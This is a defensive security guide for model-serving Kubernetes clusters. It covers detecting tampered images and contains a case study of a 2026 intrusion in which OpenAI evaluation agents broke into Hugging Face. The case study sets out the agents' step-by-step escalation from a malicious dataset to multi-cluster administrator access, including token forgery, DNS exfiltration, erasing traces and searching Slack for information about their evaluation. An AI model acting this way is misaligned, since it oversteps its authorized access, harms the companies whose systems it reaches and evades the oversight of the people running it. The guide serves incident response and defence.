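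Restoring the tag doesn't remove the tampered image from the nodes. In the first row, the nodes that ran the 30 malicious pods still have the image and will use it for the next pod that specifies "v2.4". Docker gave KICS users the same warning about caches and mirrors. The team has to delete the image by digest everywhere, or replace the nodes.

### Signals of a tampered image

| Signal | Where to look | Common harmless causes |
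|---|---|---|
| A running digest is not on the approved list | Pod status | A new release; images for several processor types |
| A program runs that was not in the image | Runtime sensor | Model servers that compile code for the GPU |
| A new outbound connection at start-up or when Python loads a package | Runtime sensor or flow records | Downloads of weights; usage statistics |
| A process reads credentials before the server answers its first request | Runtime sensor | Client libraries; logging in to model storage |

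The first is the most reliable. Kubernetes records each container's image digest in the pod's status, so a script can compare the digests of all running pods with the list. In the first row of the example, it would report 30 of the 60 pods. An image for both Intel and Arm processors has one digest for the whole set and one for each version, so the list needs all of them. Docker's warning about KICS lists nine malicious digests for three sets of images. The build pipeline should add each new digest to the list automatically, or every release will cause an alert.

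In most containers, a program that was not in the image is a good sign of compromise, but in model servers this check raises many false alarms. According to a discussion on vLLM's forum, several of vLLM's dependencies compile GPU code while the server runs, to suit the particular model and hardware. The image therefore includes compilers, which create new files that the server then loads. A rule that covers only new programs started as separate processes should avoid many of these false alarms. Compiling the GPU code in advance, where the software allows it, removes more of them.

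If autoscaling adds 40 pods and each opens six connections at start-up, a sensor records 240 connections within a few minutes. Grouping them by image digest and destination reduces these to six entries, because pods running the same image should connect to the same destinations. A destination that appears only with a new digest deserves attention, especially if the release notes don't explain it.

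Some clusters also start containers before the whole image has downloaded. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026) describes this method, in which the node first fetches only the manifest, then downloads files as the program needs them. The node therefore keeps contacting the registry after the pod starts, which may appear as unexpected traffic in flow records.

A server loading a large model can run for a long time before its first request. If it needs 40 minutes to fetch its weights, it will contact storage and use its cloud identity throughout. Malware that runs when Python loads a package usually acts immediately, so a detection rule can cover only the first two minutes after the process starts. This leaves far less normal activity to filter out, but the rule would miss malware that waits longer.

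Attempts to read credentials are a much better sign of an attack in pods without a mounted service-account token, but only if the sensor also records attempts that fail because the file is missing.

As in the 86-second breach, the attacker will probably have stolen the credentials before anyone responds to these alerts. A network policy that allows only approved destinations can block the upload. Looking for strange domain names is less reliable, since the domain in the LiteLLM attack looked like one the software would normally contact.

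## Tracing a whole intrusion and responding to it

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents from an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They started from worker pods and gained administrator access to Kubernetes clusters. Once inside, they relied mostly on credentials and permissions that the company's own systems had issued. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the number of agents as about 700.

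Hugging Face published a short disclosure on July 16 and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI published a technical report based on its own investigation in August, so defenders can compare the two accounts.

### From one dataset to several clusters

trackr.live and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both retell the timeline. The clock times below are noze's, in UTC.

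1. The agents published a dataset with malicious settings. The worker pod that processed it returned some of its own files, including environment variables that held credentials. The loader restricted which remote addresses a dataset could name but did not restrict local files. A second flaw in the same loader then let the agents run code in the worker.
2. From the worker, they obtained the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service and used them to log in to the API server as the node.
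3. As the node, they requested tokens for a storage driver's service accounts. The API server issued tokens valid for 24 hours.
4. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53 on Saturday, July 11, the agents used it to create a privileged pod with the node's disk mounted.
5. That pod gave them root on the node. They spread to eleven nodes, with pods that came back when someone deleted them.
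6. They read the cluster's Secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. One key let them join the company's private network at 21:23. Another credential belonged to a connector shared between clusters, which a configuration mistake had made a full administrator. It gave them cluster administration at 22:43.
7. They also read a key that signed identity tokens for Hugging Face's own services, and gained write access to some source code.

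This is probably a simplification, because many agents worked in parallel. OpenAI describes some that gained root by using the kubelet to enter an existing privileged workload, and others that used a worker's service-account token to read the connector's credential.

### Checking the numbers

The interactive replay that accompanies the timeline, also titled *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions. The daily figures in noze's summary add up to the same total, and 44% of the actions fall on July 11. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline as running from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The agents spent only about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

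OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one worker pod to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. It also counts 41 workers that ran the agents' code. The two companies differ on how far the agents got:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes on which the agents had root | Eleven | At least one |
| Clusters they administered | Two, within one second | One, plus a privileged pod in another |
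| Data they reached | Five customer datasets, plus records of search queries | Selected private data and four private code repositories |

Hugging Face can compare the agents' actions with its own platform logs, so its higher counts seem more reliable. OpenAI's "at least one" is also a minimum. The cluster counts may differ partly because the companies counted different things. OpenAI says the agents used their administrator access to read an inventory of one cluster, while Hugging Face describes what the stolen credential allowed.

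The five datasets were the only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed, and their names suggest a connection to the evaluation. The agents also took internal data, such as the code repositories.

### Signals and controls at each step

The table lists what a defender could expect to see in a similar intrusion. Hugging Face has not published a full list of what its own systems recorded.

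| Step | Expected signal | Source | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset makes a worker return its own files | A dataset whose settings name local paths | The application's log | A loader that rejects local paths |
| The worker runs the agents' code | A worker starts a shell or a download tool | Runtime sensor | A loader that treats settings only as data |
| The worker takes the node's identity | A pod contacts the metadata service; the node's role appears at a new address | Flow records; cloud-account log | Blocking the metadata service for pods |
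| The node identity requests storage-driver tokens | A node asks what it may do in `kube-system`, then requests unusually long-lived tokens | Audit log | Keeping the node's identity out of the pod, as above |
| The driver's account creates a privileged pod | A storage account creates a pod with host access | Audit log, at the Request level | A role without pod creation; an admission policy that lists what the driver may run |
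| The agents spread to eleven nodes | Similar privileged pods on many nodes; deleted pods that return | Audit log; runtime sensor | The same role and policy |
| The agents read the cluster's Secrets | One identity reads many Secrets for the first time | Audit log | Roles limited to named Secrets |
| The agents use the shared administrator credential | The connector acts in several clusters at once | Audit logs from all clusters, in one place | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
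| The agents forge identity tokens | A service accepts a token that the issuer never recorded | The service's log, compared with the issuer's | A key that never leaves protected hardware, with checks on what it signs |

Blocking the metadata service would have been one of the easiest controls to apply, and Hugging Face has since blocked it for all workloads. But this would not have stopped agents from reading the connector's credential with a worker's service-account token, which is the route OpenAI describes. Narrower roles would have helped against both routes.

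Kubernetes' own limits on node identities worked at least once. OpenAI reports that one agent logged in with a node's credentials and could read that node and its pod, but the API server refused its attempts to list other objects or read Secrets. Several such refusals for one node are worth investigating immediately.

Encrypting Secrets on disk would not have helped, because the API server decrypts a Secret for anyone RBAC allows to read it. Amazon EKS has encrypted Secrets on disk by default since Kubernetes 1.28, according to trackr.live.

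### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Several security tools produced signals, and Hugging Face says a system that uses language models to sort alerts connected them. But the system did not raise the priority of the combined alert or page the on-call team.

The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday, when fewer people are likely to be watching dashboards. Hugging Face says a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

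A team doesn't need a correlation system for the clearest signals. If a storage driver's account creates a privileged pod outside a planned upgrade, that event alone should page someone. An engineer can test this on a weekend by creating a harmless pod that matches the rule and measuring how long someone takes to acknowledge the alert.

The person who answers an alert also needs authority to act. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's responders received an alert about network scanning. They traced the activity to an evaluation run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. A written rule about which activity justifies stopping a workload would make that decision easier at night.

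### Responding in order

The team should disable a stolen credential early, but wait to issue its replacement until the intruder can no longer read the new one.

Responders should also move their discussion to a channel outside the affected systems. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation, reports that the agents searched the company's Slack workspace. They were looking for information about their evaluation, but another intruder could use the same access to follow the response.

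1. Preserve logs and memory. Copy the audit, cloud, network and sensor records to an account that no credential from the cluster can open, then capture the memory and disks of the affected nodes. Swarm traces found that the agents tried to remove traces of their work. Memory may also contain keys for decoding the intruder's traffic. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that analysts recovered after reproducing the agents' encoding. If data is still leaving, cut the network first, since that doesn't erase memory.

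2. Isolate the nodes, all at once if possible. Cordon each suspect node and use the cloud firewall to block all its traffic except the investigators' connection. Do not restart the node, which clears its memory, or drain it, which deletes pods and their files. Isolating eleven nodes one at a time would give the intruder a chance to return to the clean ones. Blocking only known bad addresses is not enough, because the agents sent commands through ordinary public services and more than a hundred single-use addresses. They also smuggled data out in DNS requests, which programs normally use to look up addresses, so the block has to cover DNS too.

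3. Cut cloud identities. Stolen cloud credentials work from other machines, so isolating the node does not stop the intruder from using them. Deny access to all sessions that the cloud provider issued before the current time, and disable any administrator credential known to be stolen. On EKS, the team must also remove the node role's access to the cluster. EKS asks AWS to confirm a node's identity, and AWS does so even for a role that is denied every permission. Healthy nodes that share the role will also lose access unless they move to a new role first.

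4. Remove the pods and whatever recreates them. Start with the permission that the intruder used to create them, which at Hugging Face was the storage driver's. Then look for Deployments, DaemonSets (which run a pod on every node), scheduled jobs, pod files on the nodes and processes running outside any container. Delete these before the pods. Look for new accounts as well. When agents broke into OpenAI's own systems in the same month, responders removed six pods and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

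5. Invalidate tokens. Include the tokens of every service account that the stolen identities were allowed to request, whether or not the log shows a request.

6. Rotate secrets and signing keys. Cover everything the intruder could have read, because disguised traffic can hide some of what they took. Change each password at the service that accepts it, since deleting a Secret from the cluster does not change the database's password. Start with keys that can create other identities. A post quoted by skybrian-links, apparently from the private-network company Tailscale, says the agents used a single stolen key to enroll 181 machines over several days. Cancelling such a key does not remove the machines already enrolled, so the team has to remove those separately.

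7. Rebuild the nodes. An intruder with root can hide changes from any tool that runs on the node. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes. OpenAI went further on its own systems and started rebuilding the whole affected cluster. That is the safer choice after an intruder has had cluster administration, because they could have changed any role or admission policy. The new nodes should use only images whose digests the team has verified.

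8. Check images and source code. Compare published images and packages with their expected digests, and review code changes since the intrusion began. Include image caches. At OpenAI, agents replaced a cached image while keeping its trusted name, though the company found no evidence that any workload ran it.

#### A clean repository can hide a build that ran

Hugging Face found that its published images and packages matched their expected digests. According to noze, the source-code review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated build that contacted an outside address. The pull request did not become part of the product, and its branch no longer exists.

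A team that compared only the current code and published packages would miss that build. The team also needs to review the build system's history and rotate any credential those builds could use. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that the absence of an unauthorized release does not mean the intruder lacked write access.

trackr.live reports that one control did work, a policy in Hugging Face's build system that blocked malicious changes to the build scripts. The policy applied when a build ran, so a pull request from a trusted integration could not bypass it.

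### What deleting a pod revokes

Deleting a compromised pod stops its program and ends its own token, but an intruder may hold many other credentials by then:

| Credential | Does deleting the worker pod end it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own token | Yes, at the API server | Deleting the pod; other services may accept the token until it expires |
| A storage-driver token requested with the node's identity | No | Deleting the driver's pod on that node |
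| A token with no link to a pod | No | Deleting its service account, or waiting for expiry |
| The node's cloud credentials | No | Denying old sessions and removing the role's access to the cluster |
| The shared administrator credential | No | Disabling it in every cluster |
| Passwords from Secrets | No | Changing them at the services that accept them |
| Forged identity tokens | No | Making every service reject the stolen signing key |

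The storage-driver tokens are easy to miss. Kubernetes normally ties them to the driver's own pod, so deleting the worker doesn't invalidate them. Restarting the driver on every affected node does, because each replacement pod has a new ID. But an intruder who still has the node's identity can request more tokens, so the team should cut off that identity first.

If the intruder obtained tokens that aren't bound to a pod, the team can delete the service account and recreate it under the same name. The new account has a different internal ID, so the API server rejects the old tokens. Pods that use the account's tokens then need a restart, but a model server without a mounted token can normally keep running.

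Responders can reduce what a stolen token can do by removing a role binding, which requires no restart. This has no effect on a credential in the `system:masters` group, because Kubernetes gives the group's members full access regardless of RBAC. The connector at Hugging Face belonged to this group, so responders in a similar case would have to disable the credential itself.

### Why a stolen signing key outlasts the tokens

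A token stops working when it expires, but someone with the signing key can create new ones at any time, for any user and with any expiry date. The issuer's log has no record of these tokens because the issuer did not create them.

According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. A service can still reject a correctly signed token, for example because the named user lacks permission. Restricting each token to one service helps against copied tokens but not forged ones, because the forger can name any service.

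OpenAI's own systems show how long such a key can remain useful. On July 13, agents stole the key that signed administrator tokens for an internal software repository. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation run found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a cache. They used it to create a new administrator token, which the repository accepted, without needing any malware left over from the earlier intrusion.

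Replacing the key does not immediately solve the problem. Services usually keep a local copy of the public keys they trust, and continue to accept the old key until they refresh that copy. Suppose a team removes a stolen key from the published list at 10:00:

| Service | Refreshes its keys every | Accepts forged tokens until, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Model downloads | 5 minutes | 10:05 |
| Billing | 1 hour | 11:00 |
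| Internal search | 12 hours | 22:00 |

If the team restarts the search service at 10:10 and the service loads the new list, its exposure ends almost 12 hours sooner. Because trackr.live suspects that few teams know these intervals, it recommends writing them down before an incident.

In a routine key rotation, services accept both the old and new keys for a while so that users stay logged in. After a theft, that overlap also keeps the intruder logged in. The team should remove the old key immediately, even though legitimate users will have to log in again.

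Protected hardware can prevent someone from copying the private key, as with the cluster's own signing key, and AWS's key service supports the type of key stolen from Hugging Face. But an intruder in a pod that is allowed to ask the service to sign anything can still obtain forged tokens until someone removes that permission. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small signing service in front of the key to check each token's user, destination and lifetime before requesting a signature.

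### How long a human has to act

The intervals vary from seconds to hours. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes another intrusion by an AI agent, which the security company Sysdig observed.

| Interval | Duration |
|---|---|
| Using one stolen credential to administer two clusters at Hugging Face | Within 1 second |
| Malicious package arriving to credentials leaving, in the 86-second breach | 86 seconds |
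| Start of Sysdig's intrusion to theft of an internal database | Within 1 hour |
| Privileged pod to cluster administration at Hugging Face | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| First code in a worker to administrative access across clusters | Under 13 hours |

On July 11, the agents averaged one action about every 11 seconds. Even so, if an alert about the privileged pod had paged someone within five minutes, that person would have had 2 hours and 45 minutes before the agents gained cluster administrator access. That would probably have been enough time to isolate a node and remove the driver's permission to create pods.

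The most dangerous step would have been fast for a human intruder too, because one credential already worked in several clusters. trackr.live argues that the excessive permissions mattered more than the speed, and the intervals support this. No on-call engineer can respond within a second, so only a narrower credential could have prevented that step. Ordinary configuration mistakes are still more damaging when the intruder is an agent, because it can try to exploit many of them at once and keep going through a weekend.

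Elastic lists behaviours that suggest an automated intruder, such as repeating a command seconds after it succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed one. It recommends using these as context, not for blocking. After containment, a group of agents may keep trying revoked credentials, and the refused requests can reveal machines that responders have not yet found.

#### Reading 17,000 actions

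Hugging Face's analysts used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, a job the company says would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own servers. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

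A company that runs inference may already have the hardware for this, but the model should run outside the affected cluster, where the intruder cannot read or alter the analysis. Testing it beforehand on logs from an old incident would show whether it refuses the work or misses important events.

### What a live service can automate

Automatic containment has to be quick, but a false alarm, including one that an intruder triggers deliberately, must not easily take the model offline.

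| Action | Effect of a false alarm | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Page a responder and copy the logs | An interruption and some storage | Automatic |
| Block new outbound connections from a loaded model server | Usually none for users, if the server only answers prompts | Automatic |
| Cordon a node | New pods must go elsewhere | Automatic, with a limit on the number of nodes |
| Remove one copy from service and keep it for inspection | Less capacity until a replacement loads | Automatic, if enough other copies are running |
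| Isolate a GPU node | Every model on it goes offline | A person, unless other nodes can take the load |
| Disable a role that many nodes share | Those nodes may lose access to the cluster | A person |
| Replace a signing key | Users have to log in again | A person |

Blocking outbound connections suits a model server particularly well, because a server with its weights already in memory can keep answering users while an intruder can no longer upload what they find. The rule should allow replies to incoming requests and any internal connections the model needs, such as those between GPUs on different nodes. New copies of the server must fetch their weights, so they need a separate rule until they finish loading. An agent pod that uses outside tools would stop working, but a person can resume it later from its saved workspace.

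Network plugins differ in whether a new rule closes connections that are already open. To find out, an engineer can start a long upload from a test pod, apply the block and check whether the upload stops. The same test should include a DNS lookup of an external domain name.

A controller can take a pod out of service without deleting it by changing its labels, so that the load balancer stops sending it requests and its Deployment starts a replacement. The original pod keeps running with its network blocked so that investigators can examine it. It also keeps its GPU, so the replacement needs another GPU to be free.

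Suppose a service has 20 copies of a model, each of which takes 25 minutes to load, and a new release triggers false alarms on all of them. Without a limit, automation could remove every copy and take the service offline for at least 25 minutes. A limit of two removals at a time would keep 90% of the capacity. In a real intrusion affecting 12 copies, the same limit would leave ten compromised copies serving users. The outbound block could cover all 20 copies immediately, and when automation reaches the removal limit, it should page someone to decide on the rest.

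Isolating a whole node also has a delayed effect, because Kubernetes normally begins replacing an unreachable node's pods after about five minutes. If the cluster has no spare GPUs, the replacements wait, and the service runs with fewer copies until someone finds capacity. A responder should check for spare GPUs before isolating several GPU nodes, although continued theft of credentials may be worse than an outage.

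The containment tool is an attractive target because it can change pods and nodes across the cluster. It should run under its own account, away from inference workloads, and without permission to create pods or read Secrets. An admission policy can limit it to changing specific labels and cordoning nodes. The team also needs a way to reverse each action, and can practise doing so on one copy of the model during a quiet period.
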